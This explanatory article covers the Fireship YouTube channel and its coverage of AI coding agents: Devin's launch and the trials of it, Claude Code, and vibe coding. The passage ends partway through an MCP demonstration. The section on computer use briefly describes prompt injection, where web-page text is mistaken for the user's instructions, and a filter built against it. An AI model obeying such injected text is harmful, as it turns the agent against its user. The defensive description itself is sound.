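# Fireship on Devin, AI coding agents and vibe coding

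## The channel, its format and its sponsors

Fireship is a YouTube channel about programming, started in 2017 by Jeff Delaney, a self-taught web developer who lives in Arizona. It mostly publishes short, fast, joking videos on programming languages, developer tools and technology news. CreatorDB's *Fireship* (2026), a profile from a company that tracks online creators, gives it 4.24 million YouTube subscribers as of 25 July 2026 and ranks it among the largest channels for software developers. The profile, whose text is partly AI-written, describes the viewers as mostly male and mostly aged 18 to 34, with a core audience in the United States and a notable group in India.

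AI that writes software became one of the channel's main subjects after ChatGPT appeared. Fireship's coverage runs from Devin to the more independent systems of 2026, and includes Anthropic's Claude Code and the 2025 craze for vibe coding. The start-up Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI and accepting its code without reading it closely. Many viewers write code for a living, so the jokes in these videos are about their own work.

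### From Angular tutorials to The Code Report

According to YesPress' *Jeff Delaney*, an unsigned online biography, Delaney learned to code so that he could build a website for his parents' bamboo nursery. He opened the channel on 7 April 2017 as Angular Firebase, named after two Google products. Angular is a framework for building web applications, and Firebase provides them with a database, logins and hosting. His first video explained how to keep the test version of an Angular application separate from the live one. Delaney also had some hands-on experience of machine learning before he began joking about it. According to Patterson's *Fireship.io*, a set of notes on a podcast interview, he had entered machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle but gave them up because they took too much time.

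YesPress dates the change of name to 2019, and the channel's video descriptions are consistent with that. LunarCrush's *@Fireship Fireship*, a page on an analytics site, reproduces well over a hundred of the channel's titles and descriptions. In those descriptions, Delaney sent viewers to his Angular Firebase site in November 2018 and to a Fireship site by January 2019.

The channel made its name with the format "100 Seconds of Code". YesPress quotes Delaney as saying that he takes "complex topics that would take 30 minutes to explain" and covers them in 100 seconds. The earliest example in LunarCrush's list dates from December 2019 and covers big-O notation, the standard way of describing how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. Dozens more followed, on topics such as Python, C and Kubernetes.

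The Code Report, the channel's series of news videos, came later. Its label first appears in the same list in March 2022, on a video about running Linux on an Apple laptop. Early episodes covered licence disputes, new frameworks and Reddit's prices. By early 2025, most of the Code Report videos on the list were about AI models or tools.

### Titles, jokes and verdicts

A news video usually lasts a few minutes. The one on vibe coding from March 2025, which a Vietnamese mirror site lists as *Giải thích về virus tinh thần "mã hóa rung cảm"…*, runs for four minutes and 47 seconds. Wizdeo's *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023), the introduction to a filmed interview, highlights his "enigmatic voice" and dry humour. After the jokes, a video usually demonstrates its subject or explains how it works. The descriptions often announce a demonstration with the catchphrase "let's run it".

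The description of a September 2024 short on "rubber duck debugging" illustrates the channel's style, because it reads like the narration. It is three in the morning, the code is broken, "You have no idea where your kids are", and writing an operating system kernel from scratch is starting to look like a mistake. The remedy is to explain the code, line by line, to a rubber duck. This is real advice that programmers have followed for decades. The tone doesn't change between the jokes and the advice, and a viewer has to know some programming to tell them apart.

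The titles make even stronger claims. In June 2022 Fireship presented Web5, a plan for a decentralised web, as "The Web3 Killer". In March 2025 it said TikTok had released a "React Native killer", React Native being a popular toolkit for phone apps. In July 2025 it called Amazon's code editor Kiro the "Cursor killer". Fireship applied the label to three products in unrelated parts of the industry in about three years, which looks much more like a headline formula than a series of findings.

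Fireship's titles can exaggerate a product's faults as well as its strengths. In August 2025 Fireship claimed in a title that a Google image model "just killed Photoshop", but asked in the description how good the model was in the real world. Five weeks later Fireship introduced OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 as a "slop machine" (slop is slang for mass-produced AI junk), but in the description rated it more accurate, realistic and controllable than anything before it. Anyone judging by the titles alone would have misread Fireship's view of both models, or at least been far too sure of it.

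The evidence for the videos named in this section comes only from their titles and descriptions, not from transcripts. A description is a good guide to what a video covered, which products it compared and who sponsored it, but it often ends with a question, and is then a poor guide to the answer given in the video.

### Assistants and agents

Some of the confusion about AI coding, on YouTube and elsewhere, comes from using one phrase for different products. A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a programmer directs each step. A coding agent carries out a whole task by itself, planning the work, running commands, editing files and checking the results.

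If a shop's checkout page rejects valid postcodes, a programmer using an assistant finds the faulty file, asks for a correction, reads it, accepts or rejects it, and runs the tests. A programmer using an agent hands over the bug report and waits. The agent searches the project, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again and submits a finished change, which may span a dozen files.

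An agent saves more time than an assistant, but more can go wrong. A person has to accept an assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, while an agent may make ten more edits that build on its first mistake before anyone checks.

Products also move from one category towards the other. Cursor began as a code editor built around an assistant and later became an agent as well. In *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), its chief executive, Michael Truell, says that programming used to mean typing code into a blank page, and that programmers can now increasingly step back from the code and ask an AI for what they want. A joke about "AI coding" from 2023 therefore has a different target from one made in 2026, even if the wording is the same.

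### The "Proompt Engineer"

Fireship's 2023 style of joke can still be seen in a short published on 9 May of that year, "A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer" (the misspelling is deliberate). A prompt engineer writes instructions for an AI model, and the press wrote a lot about the job's salaries that spring. In April, *How to Get a Six-Figure Job as an AI Prompt Engineer* (Popli, 2023) reported that some of these jobs could pay up to $335,000 a year.

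Topview's *A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer* is a machine-written summary, so it is only a rough guide. It describes the hero as Jeff, a 25-year-old from San Francisco with a salary of $369,000. His tasks for a supposedly relaxed day are seven web apps, three iPhone apps, 22 new JavaScript frameworks, a compiler and an operating system kernel. If the summary has the figure right, the invented salary is only about a tenth above the top of the real range. The absurd parts are the workload and the idea that anyone could get through it by typing requests to a chatbot.

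Delaney's short made fun of people who expected a fortune for prompting, but he took the practice itself seriously. On 5 April 2023, five weeks before the short, he had published a straight tutorial called "Masterclass: AI-driven Development for Programmers", which teaches how to build a web application by prompting. Its description says that tools such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 "are changing the way programmers write code".

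Almost exactly two years later, Fore (2025) called the job title obsolete in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*. Neither the short's title nor its description contains a forecast, although the short looks prescient in hindsight. Fireship presented the character as a "future software developer" and tagged the video as humour.

### The investor

The channel is no longer a one-man business. Electrify Video Partners, a British firm that invests in YouTube channels, says on its website that it invested in Fireship in 2024 and has since been "developing new content, strengthening the team" and expanding the brand across platforms. YesPress, however, claims that Delaney built the channel without a media company or a production team. That may be true of the early years, but Electrify's first-hand statement is better evidence for the period when Fireship was covering coding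 agents.

Electrify's page doesn't state the price of the deal or the size of any stake. Tubefilter's *Creator funding firm Electrify invests in education YouTube channel Veritasium* (2023) reports that the firm typically takes a stake in the channels it backs, and that a company representative said its deals range from several hundred thousand dollars to many millions. Backing from Capital D, a private equity fund, lets Electrify invest up to $85 million in channels and similar businesses. In a profile of the firm, Alejandro Cremades lists advertising revenue and brand partnerships among its sources of income.

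Fireship has kept growing under the new arrangement. Electrify's *Our creators*, an older version of the investor's listing, shows 4.2 million subscribers and 660 million lifetime views, and the current page shows 4.3 million and 760 million.

### The sponsors

Sponsorship seems to have grown a great deal over the same period. Of the 41 videos from 2025 in LunarCrush's list, 38 have an offer or a link from an outside organisation in the description, compared with about a quarter of those from 2024. The count is rough, since LunarCrush selects videos by engagement and cuts many descriptions short, but a gap that wide is probably real. Electrify's arrival is one plausible cause. Another is that software start-ups, many of them selling AI tools, had money to spend on reaching programmers in 2025 and might have sponsored the channel anyway.

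Several of the sponsors sell AI coding products:

| Sponsor | What it sells | Subject of the sponsored video | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevGPT | AI code generation | Bun, a program for running JavaScript | September 2023 |
| CodeRabbit | AI code review | TikTok's app framework; AI bots on Reddit; Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder; a version of Linux | March to September 2025 |
| Augment | AI help with writing code | Meta's Llama 4 models | April 2025 |
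| Warp | A command-line program with AI agents | Google DeepMind's virtual worlds | August 2025 |
| Blitzy | Code generation for large companies | OpenAI's Sora 2 | October 2025 |
| Junie | JetBrains' coding agent | OpenAI's developer conference | October 2025 |
| Traycer | A tool for directing coding agents | An outage at Amazon's cloud service | October 2025 |

Most of these sponsors advertised on videos about something other than their own products, so the pairings give less support than one might expect to the concern that sponsorship will lead the channel to treat AI coding leniently. The first look at Claude Code carried an advertisement for a database, the vibe coding video one for Grammarly, and the Kiro video one for Brilliant, which sells online courses. The closest to a direct conflict is CodeRabbit's sponsorship of a video on Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing code, but CodeRabbit's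 business is reviewing code, whichever model wrote it.

It is also unclear which way a sponsor would want Fireship's verdict to lean. CodeRabbit, a sponsor in September 2025, offered to "catch all your AI slop code". Such a company benefits when programmers use AI heavily but distrust its output, and much of Fireship's material shares that attitude. The sponsor may have been attracted by the attitude, or years of such sponsors may help to sustain it. The list of sponsors is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them would take the contracts, or a series of verdicts that favoured paying firms over their rivals.

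Sometimes a video's sponsor also makes the product it features. In a November 2025 video, Fireship connected Claude Code to a headset that reads brain waves. The video's description opens with a link to the headset's maker, Neurosity. Such a video is weak evidence of Fireship's opinion of the product.

In July 2021, Delaney told viewers of a video on the database MongoDB that he had worked with the company "to prioritize this video" but "had full creative control of the content". In the same period he marked some videos as "NOT sponsored", and in February 2023 he said that no company had paid for a place on his list of new databases.

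These assurances cover databases and web tools, and they all predate Electrify's investment. No similar statement is known for the AI coding videos. It is also unclear who now writes the scripts, since Electrify's work "developing new content" and "strengthening the team" may mean supplying writers, editors or advertising sales staff. It is therefore safer to attribute jokes made since 2024 to "Fireship" than to "Delaney".

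## Devin's launch and the doubts that followed, March 2024 to January 2025

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, the company's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), called Devin "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Devin worked inside an isolated computing environment with its own command line, code editor and web browser, which let it test its work and look up documentation as it went.

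Cognition published short demonstrations with the announcement. In one, Devin read a blog post and then ran the image-generating software it described. In others, it built a website and put it online, and set up the training of a language model when given only a link to a research project. Cognition had also tried Devin on paid jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Wu wrote that "it could do those too". Very few people could check these claims, because Devin was in early access with a waiting list.

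### What the SWE-bench score measured

The announcement's main quantitative evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a test made from 2,294 real issues (bug reports or feature requests) in popular open-source Python projects. For each issue, the test's designers collected the change that human programmers had made to resolve it, including at least one automated check that failed before the change and passed afterwards. An AI system gets the issue's text and a copy of the project from before that change, and must write its own change. It gets credit only if all the checks pass.

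Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted. The best earlier system resolved 1.96% when a separate search program chose which files it should edit, and 4.80% with "assistance", when it was told exactly which files to edit. Devin had no such help. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, says Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, a random quarter of the test. Chance could easily move the score by two or three percentage points in a sample of that size, but it couldn't account for a nine-point lead.

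The comparison was still uneven, as Cognition acknowledged. The earlier scores came from language models that had to produce a change without trying it out. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each issue and could explore the whole project and run tests as it went. Nearly three quarters of its successes took more than ten minutes, which Cognition saw as a sign that repeated attempts were helping. The result was good evidence for building agents but weaker evidence that Cognition had the best underlying model.

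One of Cognition's examples shows why repeated attempts matter. An issue report for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, suggested a line of code that used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the line, ran a test, saw the error and corrected it, whereas a model with a single attempt would have submitted the mistake.

In another scikit-learn issue, Devin had to add the same option to all the library's data sets. It missed two and failed, because SWE-bench gives no credit for partial work, even if a colleague might have found it useful. The test was also unfair in another case, where a hidden check required the exact wording of an error message that nobody could have guessed from the issue. When Cognition showed Devin the final checks in advance, Devin's success rate on a sample of 100 rose to 23%.

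Cognition also acknowledged that Devin's underlying models might have seen these well-known projects in training, though the rival models had the same advantage. Its staff removed later versions of the code from Devin's copy and read the successful runs to check that Devin hadn't found the answers online.

All this makes the score fairly credible, but by its maker's own count, Devin still failed about six issues in seven. "The first AI software engineer" was a generous name for a product with that record, even if no other system scored nearly as well at the time.

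### Fireship's coverage

LunarCrush's list of Fireship's videos has nothing about Devin, either at the launch or at the general release in December 2024. The list is only a selection, so Fireship may well have covered both events, but this evidence is not enough to attribute any joke, verdict or forecast about Devin to the channel.

The list shows that Fireship had noticed the idea before Devin appeared. On 21 February 2024, in the description of a video about the code editor Zed, it linked to Magic, another start-up working on AI that writes software, with the label "Magic Code Coworker". On the day of Devin's launch, it published a long tutorial on Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Devin runs in a Docker container, but the timing was presumably a coincidence.

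In July 2024 Fireship offered to teach viewers how to build "a futuristic workforce of AI agents" with software from Nvidia. The video's description opens with a link to Nvidia's free trial, so it reads more like promotion than a considered opinion of agents. Two months later Fireship tried v0, an AI tool for building the visible parts of a website, and said in the title that this kind of work was "changing quickly". This claim was more modest than Cognition's and concerned a narrower tool.

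The video on the list that comes closest to addressing programmers' jobs is "The amazing but unsettling future of technology", from 3 January 2025. In its description, Fireship promises a look at trends that will affect programmers and links to a tracker of technology jobs, but doesn't mention Devin or say that AI will take those jobs.

### Praise and suspicion in the first weeks

Some people who tried Devin were impressed. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive in practice". Wu's announcement thanks Collison by name among Cognition's supporters, so he wasn't a disinterested witness. Ashlee Vance, a Bloomberg reporter, is a better one. According to Freethink's *Startup unveils “world’s first” complete AI software engineer*, Vance found that Devin took five to ten minutes to create a website from scratch,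 and judged it "well ahead of the other coding assistants in many respects".

However, a new website is an easy request because there is no existing code to break and a wide range of results will do. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, also had access to Devin and found it slow and prone to breaking.

Programmers without access could judge Devin only by the videos. *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, made this complaint and described Devin as a "heavily work-in-progress prototype". It also noted how much fear the announcement had caused. Even programmers who doubted that the products worked could be alarmed that Cognition was presenting Devin as a possible replacement for an engineer and that Magic, the start-up Fireship had linked to in February,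 was aiming for a "superhuman software engineer".

Others worried about what would happen if Devin did work. In *On Devin*, the AI commentator Zvi (2024) noted that Devin built and deployed whole websites in the demonstrations without anyone directly asking it to. "What could possibly go wrong?" he asked. *Breakthrough in AI agents*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his article, lists worries that include poorly maintained code piling up and the danger of giving an agent both sensitive data and the power to run any program. Better performance would answer the newsletter's complaint about a half-finished prototype, but it would make the problem of access more serious, because people would trust the agent with more.

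### The Upwork demonstration

The most damaging criticism of the launch concerned the Upwork job. In Cognition's video, Devin gets an existing computer vision model to run, samples the results and writes a report. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a video comparing the job with what Devin had delivered. The video spread quickly among programmers, and Changelog News' *Devin's Upwork "side hustle" exposed* led with it.

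Brown's first point was that Cognition had picked the job, which involved finding damage in pictures of roads. Companies always pick their demonstrations, and that isn't dishonest. But a hand-picked success doesn't show what share of Upwork's jobs Devin could do, and Wu invited viewers to assume the share was large by saying "it could do those too".

Brown's second point was that a human freelancer would have needed several pieces of information from the customer before starting, and Devin asked for none of them. He regards finding out what the customer needs, and sometimes proposing something easier, as the hard part of a programmer's job. SWE-bench couldn't have revealed this weakness. In Cognition's runs, Devin received the text of the issue and no further input from anyone, so asking a good question wouldn't have raised its score.

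Brown then did the work himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*. He accused Cognition of not telling the truth about what Devin could do. One job is too few to estimate a failure rate, and an experienced developer is a demanding standard. But Cognition had chosen this example to show the public, so one would expect it to show Devin performing well.

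### A month of trials at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024 at $500 a month. By then investors valued the company at $2 billion, according to the newsletter article *Devin AI launches*, which also mentions "several debunking YouTube videos". The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #118* says Devin looked less useful to hands-on engineers than a code editor with built-in AI, but might have a place in larger code bases.

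A much fuller test followed within weeks. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe giving Devin 20 tasks at Answer.AI, a research company that regularly tries out AI tools for developers. They counted three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results.

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 |
| Research | 3 | 1 |
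| Analysing or modifying existing code | 9 | 0 |

Devin did well on Husain's first task, which was to copy information from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services, wrote the program, and guided him through the menus in Google's control panel where he had to set up access. The job took about an hour, including only a few minutes of Husain's own time. The code was wordy but it worked. A programmer would gladly hand off this kind of tedious, well-documented work.

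Devin failed at a task that looked very similar. The team asked it to fetch one author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, skipping any behind a paywall. Devin could browse the web and write code, and suitable tools already existed, but it got stuck trying to extract information from the page's underlying code and eventually stopped. The team found no pattern that would have let them predict which of two such tasks would work.

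Some of the failures also took a long time to recognise. When the team asked for a small example of a custom colour theme, Devin produced an app that looked right, but the theme had no effect and the colours were the defaults. On another task, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a check for conflicting data, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service Railway doesn't allow, and made up features that Railway doesn't have. Husain and colleagues rated that task inconclusive because it had been impossible from the start, though a good engineer would have told them so.

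The grading was not harsh, since the third success was research on building a chatbot that came with code that was not fully correct. But the sample is small, and some of the tasks relied on Answer.AI's own tools, which probably appear little in an AI model's training data. Husain replied that he hadn't had this trouble with Cursor, where he could correct the AI in small steps. All three authors preferred tools that left the programmer in charge, which in 2024 meant assistants rather than agents.

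Three successes in 20 is 15%, very close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published in March, though many people took the trials as a refutation of the company's claims. The tasks were so different from the benchmark's that the match is partly luck. Devin's failure on all nine tasks involving existing code isn't surprising either, because a system that solves about one such problem in seven will fail nine in a row roughly a quarter of the time. The trials contradicted the demonstrations and the job title much more than the benchmark.

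Fireship later shared at least one of these doubts, about companies' own test results. In July 2025 it wrote that Elon Musk had "trust me bro" benchmarks for his company's model Grok 4, and a month later that the benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-5 "aren't adding up". Neither remark is about Devin, and such distrust was common by then, so the remarks don't show foresight. Brown's point about questions for the customer and Answer.AI's point about unpredictable failures don't appear in any of Fireship's 2024 descriptions on LunarCrush's list, though it may have raised them in the videos.

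### What became of Devin

Answer.AI tested an early product, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Devin stayed on the market despite its poor reputation, and in April 2025 its entry price fell from $500 to $20 a month, with further charges for use, according to gentic.news' *Devin*, a page in a directory of AI tools. The cut weakened one of the objections from January, because a tool that fails often is much easier to justify at $20 than at $500, but a programmer can still lose hours to a bad attempt.

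Cognition also used Devin on its own code. In *Inside Devin* (2025), a Lenny's Podcast interview from May of that year, Wu said the company had only about 15 engineers and they used "a ton of Devin" to build Devin. According to the episode's title, Devin was on course to write half of the company's code that year. Cognition later released SWE-1.5, its own model for software engineering, and Codemaps, a feature that explains how a piece of software fits together. It promoted Codemaps as an alternative to "inscrutable slop", a problem similar to the one Answer.AI had complained about.

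Investors kept funding Cognition despite the doubts. Contrary Research's *Cognition*, a company profile updated in February 2026, puts the total raised at $896 million, more than 40 times the $21 million round announced with Devin, and the staff at 286. The profile still cites the SWE-bench score from March 2024 as evidence of Devin's ability. The directory page gives a more recent score of about 40% for SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but that is a different test, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much Devin has improved.

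The biggest change was in what Cognition said Devin was for. The launch demonstrations had included new websites and freelance jobs. Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, said in his talk *Multi-Agent Frontiers* that the company was "really focused specifically on working within existing code bases", because the problem gets harder as they grow. Devin had completed none of the nine tasks of this kind that Answer.AI gave it. The directory page now lists a 67% merge rate for Devin on "defined tasks", meaning that programmers accept about two thirds of the changes it submits when someone has first specified what they want.

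## Claude Code and the vibe coding craze, October 2024 to March 2025

In October 2024, while Devin still had a waiting list, Anthropic let developers try an agent that wasn't limited to programming. The agent used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate an ordinary desktop computer. A program sent Claude a screenshot, Claude replied with an action such as a click or typing, and the program carried it out and sent a new screenshot. Fireship covered the feature on 23 October in "Claude has taken control of my computer".

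The title plays on an old fear about AI, but Claude was not yet very good at using a computer. According to *Claude Controls Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude succeeded about 15% of the time on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The next-best system succeeded about 8% of the time, and people 72%.

A clumsy agent can still do harm, especially if a web page contains text that it mistakes for its user's instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic's documentation describes a filter that looks for such text in screenshots and makes Claude check with the user before going on. The company still recommends keeping Claude away from sensitive data, and offers a ready-made setup in an isolated Docker container like Devin's. A viewer who used this setup would have given Claude control of a container, which is much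 less alarming than control of their own computer.

The feature has since improved. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls the latest models "a significant step forward" at this work. Martzolff (2026) lists a second Fireship video on the subject from that spring.

### How Claude Code works

Anthropic's next agent worked with text and code, which suit a language model much better than screenshots. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic's launch announcement of 24 February, introduced a new model and Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers "delegate substantial engineering tasks" from the terminal, the text window where they type commands. Claude Code was a limited research preview.

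Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add due dates to a to-do app. Claude Code searches the project to find out how the app stores tasks, then edits the storage code and the form where users enter a task. It writes a test and runs it. If the test fails because older tasks have no date, it reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again. Once the test passes, it can save the change and send it to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer would have to copy the code and error messages back and forth.

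When Claude Code launched, programmers kept a good deal of control over this cycle. The technology newsletter Every noted in its review that Claude asked the user to accept or reject its changes at each step. Programmers could read every edit before deciding, but they could also approve them all without reading.

Fireship published its first look, *Claude 3.7 goes hard for programmers…* (Fireship, 2025), the next day. In the description, the channel called Claude Code "impressive" and offered a tutorial and a comparison of the new model with OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. "Goes hard" is slang for performing outstandingly. The description contains no test results, prices or account of what Fireship built, so it shows that the channel liked the tool but gives little idea of how thoroughly the channel had tested it.

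Other evidence from the period supports the praise. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of SWE-bench with issues that people had checked for fairness. Devin's 13.86% a year earlier came from the original test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the change of test probably explains only part of such a large gap.

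Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked on a competing product at Sourcegraph, had used Claude Code for only a couple of days when he called it "clunky as hell" but ruthless at fixing old bugs in his code. He said it made its rivals, including his own company's product, feel antiquated. Willison (2025) quoted the remark on 9 March.

Yegge also compared it to "a wood chipper fueled by dollars". In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2025) gives the model's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. These small charges add up because an agent reads many files and then its own error messages, and the user pays for all of it. The Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code* puts average spending at $6 a day per user. Over 20 working days that comes to $120, six times the $20 monthly price of Cursor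 but less than a quarter of what Devin had cost at its general release. Some Anthropic engineers had apparently spent more than $1,000 in a day.

### Karpathy's definition

Three weeks before Claude Code appeared, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a careless way of using such tools. In a post on X on 2 February 2025, he described "a new kind of coding" in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI without comment, which usually fixed the problem. The code grew beyond what he could comfortably follow. He said that the process was "not really coding" and that it "mostly works".

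Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, count 185 words in the post and compare it with earlier philosophies of programming that each took a book to set out. Such a short post left a lot undefined, and programmers were soon asking whether occasionally editing a line by hand still counted as vibe coding.

Karpathy's definition of vibe coding depends on how people treat the code much more than on which tool they use. Someone who reads and tests each of Claude Code's changes isn't vibe coding in his sense, even if the AI wrote every line.

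### The "mind virus" video

Fireship covered vibe coding on 26 March in "The 'vibe coding' mind virus explained…". In the description, Fireship called it "the latest craze in the programming world" but also invited viewers to "learn how to vibe code properly". The title disparages vibe coding while the invitation encourages it, and the video seems to have been similarly mixed.

Two secondhand accounts describe the video. Merge Society's *Vibe Coding* is an unofficial article that appears to retell the video and add its own material, and Chaindesk's *The "vibe coding" mind virus explained…* is a machine-written summary. Neither is good evidence for Fireship's exact words, but they agree on the main examples and most of the advice.

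The success story was a multiplayer online flight simulator. Merge Society says its maker vibe coded it and made a lot of money selling advertising space in the game. It names him as "Peter Levels", apparently meaning the independent developer Pieter Levels. Chaindesk credits the game to "Apex Indie", which looks like a garbled version of a phrase such as "apex indie hacker". Levels is therefore likely the maker, but neither account is reliable enough to confirm this or to support a figure for the game's income.

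The failure came from a thread on a Reddit forum for computer science students, labeled "Vibe Coding Failure" in Fireship's description. A man had vibe coded an online subscription service and attracted paying customers. According to Merge Society's version of his complaint, strangers then used up his allowance on outside services, got around the subscription and filled his database with junk, and he was slow to work out why. In the article, he ends up begging for his old job at Popeyes, a fried chicken chain, which is best read as a joke.

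His problems fit some common beginners' mistakes. Programs use secret keys to connect to paid services, and if the code puts a key in a web page, any visitor can copy it and run up the bill. If the code checks for a subscription only in the visitor's browser, the visitor can skip the check. The app looks normal in both cases, so someone who judges it only by using it won't notice the mistake.

Bugs also mattered less in the game than in the subscription service. A bug may even make a silly flight simulator funnier, but a subscription service has to protect customers' accounts and payments. Merge Society adds that Levels had years of experience. His game is therefore weak evidence that a beginner could do the same, and the failed service gives experienced programmers little reason to avoid the method.

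Fireship seems to have been criticizing the hype, the volume of shoddy software and the people who sell things they can't repair. Most of its advice was about how to write code with AI while doing less damage, and it didn't tell viewers to stop.

### Fireship's advice

Fireship began by recommending popular technology. Language models are trained on public code, which contains far more examples of React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, than of an obscure alternative. So a model is more likely to use features that don't exist when it writes code for the alternative. Devin may have had the same trouble with Answer.AI's in-house tools. But a programmer who follows this advice may choose a tool because the AI handles it well, even when another would suit the project better.

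The next tip was to use version control, usually Git, which stores successive versions of a project. If an agent rewrites a dozen files in response to one badly worded request, a programmer who saved a version beforehand can undo all the changes in seconds. Git doesn't check code for flaws, however, so a security hole that nobody has noticed will stay in every saved copy. Fireship linked to its own Git course in the description, so it had something to gain from this tip, but nearly any professional programmer would have given the same advice.

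Fireship also told viewers to act like a product manager, the person who decides what a piece of software should do, and to break a large requirement into small steps. Small steps help because a programmer can check each one and catch errors early. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. Checking takes time, though, and much of the appeal of Karpathy's method was skipping it.

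The advice for designing an app was to give the AI context, such as screenshots and documentation. An AI told only to "make a nice settings page" has to guess at the rest and will probably produce something generic. A screenshot of the app's other pages shows the colours, spacing and layout to match, including details the programmer might not have thought to describe.

The last tip was to write well, and according to Chaindesk it led into an advertisement for Grammarly, a writing tool. The tip is reasonable, because the prompt is most of what a vibe coder contributes. But deciding what the software should do matters more than polishing the sentences, so Grammarly is less useful than the tip itself. A language model can usually handle bad spelling, and no grammar checker will flag a prompt that doesn't say who is allowed to delete an account.

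These habits would make vibe coding less chaotic, but none of them would clearly have protected the man in the Reddit thread. He could have chosen React, saved every version and written good prompts, and still left his keys publicly exposed. He needed to know about the danger or have the code reviewed by someone who did. Merge Society does recommend protecting keys and reviewing all AI code before launch, but Chaindesk's outline includes neither point, so the article may have added them.

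### Recorded vibe coding sessions

Sarkar and Drosos collected their evidence in the same weeks. Between 17 March and 2 April 2025, they searched YouTube and the streaming site Twitch for vibe coding sessions and found 35 candidate videos, nearly 36 hours in all. They wanted recordings that showed most of a realistic project, with few cuts, while the programmer talked through what was happening. Only six clearly qualified, and one disappeared from Twitch. The researchers analysed the remaining five, about eight and a half hours in total, under nine headings that included prompting, debugging and trust.

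Two of the five videos covered the same project, so the detailed findings come from just four:

| Project | What the programmer wanted |
|---|---|
| An animated diagram of how a coding agent works | A complete diagram, though "80% of the way" proved acceptable |
| New features for members of an existing gaming website | Working features, with some fixes by hand |
| A chat program that answers questions about a user's code | A working app to turn into a public product |
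| A website that helps international students apply for jobs | User accounts, file uploads, payments and tailored CVs |

The programmers worked in cycles, in which they prompted the AI, skimmed the new code, tried the app, then prompted again or edited the code themselves. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that vibe coding still requires expertise, but for different things, such as managing the AI's context, judging code quickly and knowing when to take over.

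This is good support for Fireship's advice about context, and the cycle of prompting and testing fits the advice about small steps. The programmer with the gaming website worked through a to-do list, generating code for each feature and fixing it where necessary. The support for careful writing is more mixed, because the programmers combined detailed technical instructions with vague, high-level requests and evidently didn't think every prompt had to be precise.

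The findings fit Karpathy's definition less well, because he had stopped reading the changes, while these programmers looked over the code and came to trust the AI only as they checked its work. Sarkar and Drosos thought the meaning of vibe coding was still unsettled, so they included any session that the programmer called vibe coding. A stricter definition might have excluded most of those sessions.

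The study can't show that Fireship's tips cause better results, since it has no comparison group of people who ignored them. People who talk through their work for an audience may also be more careful than people working alone. All the programmers had some expertise, so the study leaves out the beginners Fireship was mocking.

Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* offers at least an anecdote about a beginner. Its author recalls a hot tub maintenance app that Kevin Roose, a journalist with no technical background, vibe coded for him in early 2025. He gave up on it in frustration after a few days. Almost a year later, he found that much stronger models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, had made new things possible. Some of Fireship's tips made up for weaknesses in the models of March 2025 and are less necessary with better models.

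The craze spread well beyond hobbyists. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) describes managers who set quotas for AI-generated code and students who wonder whether computer science is still worth studying. "Spell" is close to Fireship's "mind virus", but Thomas was describing a more serious problem, because employees with quotas can't ignore the craze the way hobbyists can.

### Claude and the horses

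Five days after the vibe coding video, Fireship published "I gave Claude root access to my server", a tutorial on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic had introduced this open standard in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside data and tools. Connecting five AI apps to 20 services could require 100 separate connectors without a standard, but only 25 implementations with MCP, because each app and each service needs to support it only once. OpenAI had just adopted MCP in its own software for building agents, a good sign that the standard would outlast the excitement.

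Medi's *The Rise of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an unofficial written version that follows the video closely, describes the demonstration. Fireship had a joke start-up called Horse Tinder, a dating app for horses. The app already had stored photographs, a database of horses and their matches, and an ordinary interface that its phone and web versions used to fetch data. Fireship wrote a small program, an MCP server, to connect all this to Claude's desktop app.

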